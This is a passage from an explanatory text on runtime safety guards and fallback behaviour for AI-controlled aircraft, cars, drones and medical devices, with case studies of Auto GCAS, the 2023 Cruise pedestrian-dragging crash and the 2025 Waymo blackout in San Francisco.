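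Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard of this family on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The guard continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, and mixes its commands with the pilot's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises smoothly to 1 as the margin falls to 0. This avoids calculating the gradient of h, which takes too much computation for a realistic model of an aircraft.

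In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 tests with instructions to try to break the limits, for example by steering towards the edge of the permitted airspace or diving towards a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet. The guard kept the aircraft within its airspace and altitude limits, but the g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the simplified model predicted. This is a mild case of the slippery-road problem. The guard also began to act well before the aircraft reached the minimum altitude, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept descending towards it.

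These tests involved no AI, but the theory assumes almost nothing about where the commands come from, so a pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for an AI. AI agents also fly this aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that one intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Since 2014, F-16s have carried a guard of the Simplex type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. As the aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, the pilot did not respond to a cockpit warning or the instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet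 above the ground.

The system continually simulates this one recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control when the path, plus a safety buffer, would touch the ground, and returns it as soon as the aircraft is clear.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a guard that can override a pilot can also cause a crash. If the instrument that measures the aircraft's orientation failed, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive when a part it depends on has failed, and during landing and aerial refuelling. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low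 flying or turn the system off.

To decide what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time each recovery had to spare, where zero means that the aircraft would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts only when less time than that remains, it does not interfere, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

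Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. It also states that three quarters of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

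The saves are good evidence that the system is useful, but they do not establish its failure rate, because a list of saves leaves out the failures. Even if the system had worked on 12 out of 12 occasions, a guard that fails one time in ten would have a 28% chance of matching that record. The 98% estimate implies a 0.02 probability of failure on demand, which is far higher than the one in a million that a last layer might need above an error-prone AI. The system can still save many lives here because trained pilots seldom need it.

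### Missed hazards and needless interventions

Like a runtime monitor, a guard with a larger safety buffer misses fewer hazards but intervenes needlessly more often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Suppose one version of a guard prevents 98% of crashes and every pilot leaves it on. A more sensitive version would prevent 99.5%, but its needless interventions lead one pilot in ten to turn it off. Across all pilots, it prevents 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 90%, of crashes, so the less sensitive version saves more lives.

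Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors. If the doors reopen for no reason, the passengers lose a few seconds, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on somebody.

Driverless cars are harder to place. A designer who cared only about injuries would want the guard to stop the car whenever

P × (harm from a missed hazard) > (1 − P) × (harm from a needless stop)

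where P is the probability that the hazard is real. Suppose that a missed obstacle causes a serious injury half the time, and that a needless emergency stop causes one in 10,000 cases, when somebody runs into the back of the car. The guard should then stop the car if P is above about 1 in 5,000. But at that threshold there would be nearly 5,000 needless stops for every real one, and nobody would put up with such a car. So what passengers and other drivers will tolerate, rather than the balance of injuries, may determine how sensitive the guard can be.

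Designers can reduce both kinds of mistake at once by giving the guard better information. For a car, this usually means better perception, which again involves learned components.

### Guards with and without learned perception

Auto GCAS has the advantage that a stored map is enough, because mountains do not move. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of difference to separate guards that work without any learned component from those that depend on one.

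One example of a guard without a learned component is a geofence, a boundary around the airspace in which an unmanned aircraft may fly. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back if the AI tries to fly it out. Similar virtual cages can confine many robots. Engineers can verify such a guard thoroughly even though an AI flies the aircraft. But a geofence only keeps the aircraft inside the permitted space and does not prevent it from colliding with another aircraft there.

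Sometimes designers can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing a road, so it would not need sophisticated perception.

A car on a public road has to detect pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and learned perception does this best. A guard that uses the AI's world model also inherits its mistakes, so designers could give the guard its own learned perception system and world model. But when the two models differ, the guard's may be the wrong one, and Bloomfield and Rushby think a second model adds little unless the system also compares the two.

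Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars can work without learned perception, because conventional software can detect that something solid is ahead, though it can do little more. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent collisions with cars crossing at an intersection. In another of their examples, the AI recognises a cardboard box in the road and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

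Bloomfield and Rushby also report a more optimistic view of simple guards. Crashes have many causes, but a car can do only a few things in the last second, mainly brake or swerve, so the guard may not need a detailed model of the situation. They propose building several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. One might use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, while another uses cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead on a highway and slow the car. A separate detector would recognise the conditions and select the guard. This might reduce false alarms, but the detector would also need strong assurance because it could select the wrong guard.

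*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a car with a backup perception system that doesn't use AI. The backup clusters the points measured by lidar, a laser scanner, and fits a simple shape to each cluster, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car switches to the backup only when a monitor detects an object unlike those in the AI's training data, and monitors often miss unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. A guard that checked every action against the lidar shapes would not depend on the monitor, but it would brake more often for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

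### Trusting the guard or assuring the model

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two views of how engineers can justify confidence in a system that contains AI. On the dependability view, engineers should trust the AI as little as possible and rely on a guard that they understand almost completely. On the trustworthiness view, they should build confidence in the AI itself through careful training, analysis and testing, and count this towards the safety of the whole system. In the formula h ≈ d × p, the dependability view relies on a small p, the chance that the guard fails when it has to act, while the trustworthiness view relies on a small d, meaning that the AI rarely makes dangerous errors.

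The argument for depending on a guard rather than on the AI itself is that strong assurance requires engineers to know why a critical part behaves as it does in every situation, and nobody knows this about a large neural network. A guard can be small enough to understand, and checking it doesn't get harder as the AI becomes more complex.

People who favour the trustworthiness view can point out that simple guards detect few hazards and respond late and abruptly. A car with learned perception might recognise that a pedestrian is about to step into the road and slow gently, several seconds before an emergency brake would act. For some hazards, such as blocking an ambulance, it is hard to imagine a useful check without learned perception. A car with an unreliable AI and a very good guard would keep stopping. Hobbs and colleagues favour guards but still regard them as an addition to some confidence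 in the primary controller, not a replacement for it.

It is difficult to show that a model deserves this trust. Engineers can write requirements for a perception system, list the ways it might cause harm and collect training data for each. But there is no agreed test for whether the data are sufficient, and training sets are so large that other AI systems often label them. A network's answer can be robust to small changes in its input and still be wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024 that methods for guaranteeing this robustness did not scale to a driverless car's object detector.

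Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most real systems will need some of both, as in their layered design for driverless cars, where conventional emergency braking backs up two AIs. This makes sense wherever the conventional guard can detect the hazard. On public roads, it can detect little more than solid objects in the car's path. For all other hazards, the car's safety depends on its learned components, even if no one can show that they are trustworthy.

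### Synergistic Simplex

Safety standards generally keep unverified information from learned components out of the safety layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows when a guard can use such information without losing its proof of safety.

Their design extends an earlier one, Perception Simplex, in which a lidar detector without learned components checks for obstacles that the AI has missed. For this detector, an obstacle at distance x is certain to be found if its height y satisfies

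y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. An obstacle further away has to be taller. This also sets a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. To use invented values, if k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector is sure to find an obstacle 0.85 metres high at 65 metres, so the dry-road car from the braking example could travel at 25 metres per second. An obstacle half a metre high is certain to be found only within 30 metres, which would limit the car to about 16 metres per second.

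Perception Simplex can respond only by stopping the car, and it has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a vehicle parked safely to one side. Synergistic Simplex lets the guard and the AI communicate in both directions. When the guard rejects an action, it sends the AI the obstacle's position and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the guard's check, and brakes if it doesn't. The proof extends easily to this design, because the car still takes only actions that the guard has checked or the verified backup action.

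Passing information from the AI to the guard is more dangerous, because the guard may then repeat the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a network, with arrows showing which functions depend on which. They prove that the guard must not use anything that the AI's obstacle detector depends on, since a single fault could then disable both the detector and the guard. They also exclude functions that depend on the detector, because using them would create a loop that their method cannot analyse. The guard may use lane detection, because the lane and obstacle detectors don't use each other's output. With lane positions, the guard can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignore anything further away.

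The proof covers the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection is correct. If both fail, the guard may wrongly place an obstacle outside the car's lane. Suppose that a lane fault has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe action directly and a 50% chance of misleading the guard, and that an obstacle fault that gets past the guard has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe action. When both faults are present, the paper's formulas give a 75% chance of an unsafe action without a guard, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex. Synergistic Simplex, the newer design, is therefore worse than Perception Simplex in this case, which neither proof covers.

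Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator. They imitated an AI that had missed an obstacle by recording the AI's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
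| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information removed most of the needless stops, and no car hit the obstacle beside the lane. The cars that finished took about 15 seconds, compared with the AI's 10.5. The AI in this simulator could not accept new constraints, so the researchers tested the requests for a new plan in a different simulator. There, the car got past an obstacle in its lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

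These were small experiments in clear daylight without traffic. The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car turning across it.

The condition on lane detection is the most doubtful. Lane detection is a learned component that is likely to have trouble in unusual places, such as construction zones where cones replace the painted lines. Bansal and colleagues compare the condition to the usual assumption that the brakes work, since a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe with or without a guard, but engineers can measure how often brakes fail and fit a second circuit. The two functions are also independent only in the sense that neither uses the other's output. In the experiments, both were part of one neural network and used data from the same camera and lidar. Fog or low sun could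 mislead both at once, and the proof would then no longer apply.

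## Stopping, carrying on or handing over to a person after a failure

Every guard needs a safe action to fall back on, and for a car this has so far meant braking. A machine that detects a failure can also carry on with the parts that still work, or hand control to a person. The best choice depends on where the machine is and what has failed.

### Where a stop is dangerous

A stopped train is safe partly because railway signals keep other trains off its stretch of track, but a stopped car has no such protection. The NTSB reports that in February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit the back of a Honda standing in the centre lane. The Ford's driver was using a hands-free mode that still requires the driver to watch the road. A driverless car that shut itself down in that lane would face the same danger as the Honda.

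Stopping can also cause trouble on slower streets. AI Incident Database's *ODI Resume* (2022) reproduces a notice from the US road safety regulator describing driverless Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. In both cases, the cars became obstacles that other drivers did not expect.

A robot on two legs may not be able to stop safely at all without power. Suppose its weight is concentrated 0.9 metres above its feet and it is leaning by 1 degree when the motors lose power. If it topples like a rigid pole, the lean θ grows roughly as

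θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(height/g) ≈ 0.3 seconds

and reaches 30 degrees after about 1.2 seconds. In practice the knees would probably buckle as well. Anyone standing next to the robot has about a second to get out of the way.

The emergency stop button on most factory machines cuts the power, either at once or after a controlled halt. This is a problem for a balancing robot, which needs power to crouch or sit down first. The robot also needs working motors, balance sensors and a computer, and one of these may be the part that failed.

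The International Organization for Standardization, ISO, is writing a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to a proposal for the standard on the website of the British standards body, BSI, existing standards don't cover these robots adequately. The one for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and a third doesn't apply to industrial sites. The new standard was a working draft in June 2025 and still only a committee draft in June 2026. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover walking robots in people's homes.

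### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot continue, it should come to a stopped state that engineers call the minimal risk condition, through a movement called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name "minimal risk condition" overstates the car's safety, because the document that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk is not objectively minimal. The United Nations may be moving to a more cautious name. A proposed amendment to its 2026 technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

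ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) covers two simple manoeuvres. In a straight stop the car only brakes, while in an in-lane stop it also steers to stay in its lane. A second part, on stopping on the shoulder, was a newly registered project in August 2024. The first part sets out how to choose between manoeuvres, but not how to detect a failure or when to begin one. ISO explains that the industry has not agreed on how to classify the situations that can call for a manoeuvre because there are so many.

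The shoulder is usually the safest of these places, but reaching it requires the most working equipment, because the car has to find a gap in the next lane, steer into it and recognise where the road ends. Cruise (2024) shows the consequence in its scheme of degraded states, part of a technical report filed with a Californian regulator.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
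| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip, with stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

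The worse the failure, the worse the place where the car ends up.

### San Francisco, 2023

In the Cruise crash mentioned earlier, the car dragged the pedestrian during one of these manoeuvres. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

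The technical report that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent traces the second movement to an error about where the car had been hit. The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had taken the impact, which it determined from where the sensors had been tracking an object just before. The woman was lying so low and so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side impact, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so the software did not treat this position as a stopping place.

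Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have helped, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The software had the wrong location. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor that looked for broken parts would have detected nothing when the car set off.

Such a monitor did end the dragging, more or less by accident. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made the wheels turn at different speeds. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped 3 seconds later. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. He also points out that this state called for a gradual stop. Hard braking from 7.7 mph stops a car in little more than half a second. A side camera kept her feet and lower legs in view throughout,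 but the software never identified them.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. However, an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise told NHTSA that it was recalling 950 vehicles because they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were.

Koopman thinks that after a collision a car should wait briefly for advice from a remote assistant, and should not move at all until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suspects that Cruise had designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised them for blocking traffic. Waiting for a minute mostly causes delay on a street with a 25 mph limit, but it could be fatal in a motorway lane. However, the car's world model is least reliable just after a collision,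 which is a reason to avoid any movement that isn't urgent.

Zheng and colleagues give a formal definition of a valid fail-safe manoeuvre. There must be some finite time step K such that the state x of the car satisfies

x(k) is in the safe set for every step k from 0 to K

x(k) is in the minimal risk set for every step k from K onwards

The car has to reach its stopping place within a limited time, stay there and be safe all the way. The Cruise car broke the last requirement. A program checking that requirement would still have approved the manoeuvre, because its world model would have had nobody under the car.

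### Carrying on with what still works

Even a car that only needs to reach the shoulder has to keep driving for several seconds after the failure. A fail-operational car therefore has duplicate brakes, steering, power supplies and computers. Zheng and colleagues mention that Mercedes-Benz duplicates braking and steering for its automated driving system, DRIVE PILOT, so that the car stays controllable when a component fails. The two sets of brakes and steering motors need separate power supplies, since a short circuit in a shared one would disable both sets. Duplication adds cost and weight, and the logic that switches from one set to the other can also fail.

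The backup can be weaker than the main system, as in the fail-degraded steering described at the start, but the car may then need to drive more cautiously even before anything fails. The car in the braking example needs 65 metres to stop from 56 mph. If one brake circuit fails and the other can manage only half the deceleration, it needs 117 metres. At that speed, with only 65 metres of clear road in view, the car is safe only while both circuits work. The fault shrinks the recoverable set, as a loss of grip does, and the car may already be outside it when a monitor detects the fault.

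Does the car need to keep 117 metres clear at all times? Suppose a circuit fails once in 100,000 hours, the car then needs 10 seconds to slow to a suitable speed, and traffic requires an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours. If the two events are unrelated, an emergency falls within those 10 seconds at a rate of

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × (10 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

which is low enough to accept. But a weak brake hose is most likely to burst when the car brakes hard. If just one failure in 100 happens during an emergency stop, the rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 3,000 times higher.

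Besides spare parts, the car needs a plan it can follow without its main computer. The guards described earlier store the last safe way out they found. In Zheng and colleagues' version, the planner looks for a new fail-safe path while the car drives, and the car commits to the next short stretch of road only if a verified path leads from the end of that stretch to a stop. If the planner crashes or finds nothing in the next cycle, the car follows the path it already has. For this to work when the main computer fails, a second computer must hold a copy of the path and be able to steer and brake.

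The proof assumes that other road users behave as the planner's model allows, for example by obeying traffic rules. A driver who follows too closely can still run into a car that is making a verified stop.

In the worst case, the car has lost all external information about its position. Zheng and colleagues cite a "blind safe stop" that relies only on sensors for wheel speed and steering angle. This can work over a short distance, but a car braking from 56 mph at 4 metres per second squared travels 78 metres before it stops. If its heading is wrong by 1 degree, it ends up 1.4 metres to one side. That is enough to cross the lane line, because a car in the middle of a typical motorway lane has less than a metre to spare on each side.

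### A swarm of drones

A drone in flight can't just switch off either. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for search and rescue in which complex, unpredictable software coordinates the drones, and each drone has a simple monitor on separate hardware. The monitor rates the drone's propulsion, navigation and communication as nominal, degraded or failed. If a motor is faulty, the drone limits its speed and flies on the remaining motors. If the navigation signal is poor, it lands. If it loses its radio link, it returns to base.

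The monitor also passes its ratings to the swarm, which reassigns the damaged drone's search area. The planner never assigns a degraded drone tasks that need agility, but it applies only a modest penalty to using the drone as a hovering radio relay, so the drone can still be useful. In Giacomossi and colleagues' worked example, a motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects this within 50 milliseconds and restricts the drone within 100, and the other drones take over its work within half a second.

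The limit of 100 milliseconds comes from how fast a drone rolls over when its thrust is uneven. The time it takes to tilt through an angle φ under an angular acceleration a is

t = √(2φ/a)

Giacomossi and colleagues consider a 10-kilogram drone that can recover from a tilt of up to 30 degrees (0.52 radians). They estimate that a fault takes between 80 and 150 milliseconds to tilt such a drone beyond recovery, and they take this as support for the monitor's 100-millisecond limit. But their values for the worst fault imply an angular acceleration of 120 radians per second squared, which would tilt the drone to 30 degrees in 93 milliseconds. A monitor that used its full 100 milliseconds would be about 7 milliseconds too late.

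Their reliability target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. They assume that the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself fails dangerously once in 100 million. If the monitor catches a fraction C of the computer's failures, then

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

so C must be above 0.9991, which allows the monitor to miss at most 9 failures in 10,000. This is h ≈ d × p again, with an extra term for the monitor's own failures.

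A drone that has survived one failure could suffer another on the way home. Giacomossi and colleagues put the chance of this at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a 10-minute return flight, and mistakenly describe it as below the target of 10⁻⁷. But this risk arises only after a first failure. Multiplying it by the rate of first failures gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is below the target, so their conclusion still holds.

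Nobody has built or flown this design yet, and 0.9991 is a requirement, not a measurement. It also applies to faults with clear physical signs, such as a motor that turns too slowly. The monitors for learned perception described earlier scored far below that.

### Insulin pumps

Some medical devices have to carry on after a failure because stopping would harm the patient. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, and many wear a pump that supplies small doses around the clock. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a program adjusts the dose. If the sensor fails, the program can't safely keep adjusting the dose, because too much insulin can make the wearer lose consciousness. But shutting the pump off for long is also unsafe, because within hours a person without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in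 the blood.

The pump instead falls back on a dose that doesn't depend on the sensor. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, for example, switches to a fixed rate based on the wearer's recent insulin use. If the problem persists for 90 minutes, it reverts to rates that the wearer and their doctor programmed in advance. The Omnipod 5 compares its recent automatic rate with the programmed one and delivers the lower of the two. The lower rate is usually safer because too little insulin tends to do harm more slowly than too much, which gives the wearer time to respond to the alarm and test their blood. After certain faults, many pacemakers similarly revert to a basic mode that keeps the heart beating at a preset minimum rate.

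A preset dose is a good fallback because preset doses kept people alive before automated pumps existed. But it only works if the pump detects that something is wrong. A missing sensor reading is easy to detect, but a falsely high one can cause an overdose while everything appears normal. A driverless car has no equivalent of the preset dose, since no fixed sequence of steering and braking is safe on every road.

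### Handing over to the driver

Many cars with automated driving rely on a person behind the wheel. People need time to react even when they are driving. Cruise's technical report cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expected, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. At 70 mph, a car travels 63 to 94 metres in 2 to 3 seconds.

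To take over from an automated car, a person must look up, work out what is happening and take hold of the wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Many of those studies put drivers under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The typical driver took about 4.5 seconds when watching the road and 6 seconds when reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

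The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average driver. If a car gives drivers ten seconds to take over and one in 50 takes longer, at least one handover in 50 will fail, however quickly the others respond. So the car needs an automatic stop as its last safeguard, for drivers who do not respond.

A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may also not yet be in control of the car. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover before their steering was stable again.

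All these drivers at least received a request. In a car that requires constant supervision, the driver also has to notice the problem, but may have stopped looking for one, as the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had. A camera can track where the driver is looking, but someone can look at the road while thinking about something else.

### Remote assistance

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people who can connect to the cars remotely. Aslam and colleagues include a control centre for these remote operators in their design, as a layer above the car's own monitors. When the car can't resolve a problem, a remote operator takes responsibility and can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car or send somebody to the scene.

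The Cruise crash shows how little a remote assistant can do about a fast failure. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman. A person would have needed another 2 or 3 seconds to react, so an order to stop would have arrived 7 or 8 seconds after the impact. The car came to rest at 8.8 seconds anyway. Remote help could have prevented the dragging only if the car had stayed still until an assistant responded.

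The staff also had incomplete information. According to Koopman, the car first sent them a 3-second video of the collision, and a longer one that arrived after 3 minutes still left out the dragging. At least one of them had seen the woman on the car's bonnet and heard the bumps over the live connection. Even so, there is no sign that anybody at Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did.

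Workload is the other limit. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and the company said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, an assistant is busy for 60% of the shift on average. But about 12% of the time, at least two cars need help at once, so at least one has to wait. A larger team with the same ratio copes better. With 10 assistants for 200 cars, more than 10 cars need help at once only about 4% of the time.

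This calculation fails when one event makes many cars request help at once, as a power cut in San Francisco later did. A car standing in a safe place can wait for help with passing a parked lorry, but waiting isn't tolerable when a car needs an answer to avoid harming someone. A remote assistant therefore cannot be the last safeguard for anything urgent.

### Why people are a weak last layer

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks are the hardest, and the operator does them with less practice than before because the machine now does the routine work. The operator also has to watch a machine that almost never goes wrong, and experiments since the 1940s have shown that people become worse at spotting rare signals within about half an hour.

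As AI improves, people get less practice at taking over and become worse at it. If a car needs its driver once in 1,000 hours, somebody who drives for an hour a day has to intervene about once in three years. If the AI improves a hundredfold, most drivers will never have to intervene, and those who do will have had no practice. In the formula h ≈ d × p, p rises as d falls, so the harm falls by a smaller factor than d.

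Air France Flight 447 is the standard example of a failed handover from an automated system to people. In June 2009, ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The aircraft was still flyable, and the blockage cleared within about a minute. But the crew had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

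Engineers in other industries assume that people are unreliable when they have to act quickly. In chemical plants, they commonly assume that a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. If a car's AI makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the last layer of protection can fail only once in every 4,000 times it is needed if the car is to match human drivers. A person who failed one time in ten would fail 400 times too often. British nuclear regulators expect a reactor's safety systems to work without human intervention for about the first 30 minutes after a fault.

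People do better when they have time, working controls and a source of information that the failure has not affected. In October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72, another Airbus A330, sent false readings to the flight computers, which twice pitched the nose down at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously. The pilots could tell from their other instruments and the view outside that the stall warnings were false. They recovered within seconds, with thousands of feet to spare, and landed safely at a nearby airfield.

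Human intervention also worked in San Francisco, once the car had stopped. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash, while the woman was still trapped underneath. They spoke to Cruise's remote staff through the car and asked them to keep it still while they freed her.

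## When a whole fleet fails at once

A driverless car that stops in its lane is a nuisance, but other drivers can usually get around it. If several hundred stop in the same part of a city within an hour, they can block streets and trap ambulances and fire engines behind them. Each car may be working as designed, stopping because its software can't determine a safe way to proceed.

The harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose an ambulance crosses 30 intersections on each trip. If stopped cars block one intersection in 1,000, the ambulance meets a blocked one on about 3% of its trips and takes a detour. If they block one in 20, it meets at least one on 79% of its trips, and the detour may be blocked too.

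A whole fleet of driverless cars can stop at the same moment for the same reason, because every car runs the same software. This seldom happens with human drivers. The cars also share servers, a mobile network and a team of remote assistants, and the company may update the whole fleet within days or even hours. These are common causes of failure, like the faulty program shared by the three voting computers, but here the affected machines are spread across a city.

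### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the intersection for the answer, which normally comes quickly. The times below come from Waymo's filing and from the electricity company PG&E, as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

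| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark traffic lights |
| 1:09 p.m. | Main outage begins |
| About 3 p.m. | Outage peaks; Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking or recalling the cars |
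| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still off |

The driving software mostly worked. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The problem was the queue for remote assistance. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. This may be why the first hours went smoothly and service then deteriorated so quickly.

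A backlog can also make itself worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Pictures from that evening showed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. If an assistant clears the second car in such a line, it still can't move until someone clears the first.

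Waymo logged 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and apparently could not continue without help. That adds up to at least 53 hours of standing cars, although Waymo points out that the count includes some ordinary waits in traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which fits the remaining 4%. (SFCTA also mentions more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.)

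According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At a city hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the emergency department said that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one person had spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars, which had kept cars standing, had also delayed answers on the hotline.

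Waymo blames most of the gridlock on the outage, which is plausible, since the city had advised residents to stay at home. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had far fewer cars, and said after the blackout that it was adapting them to its current scale.

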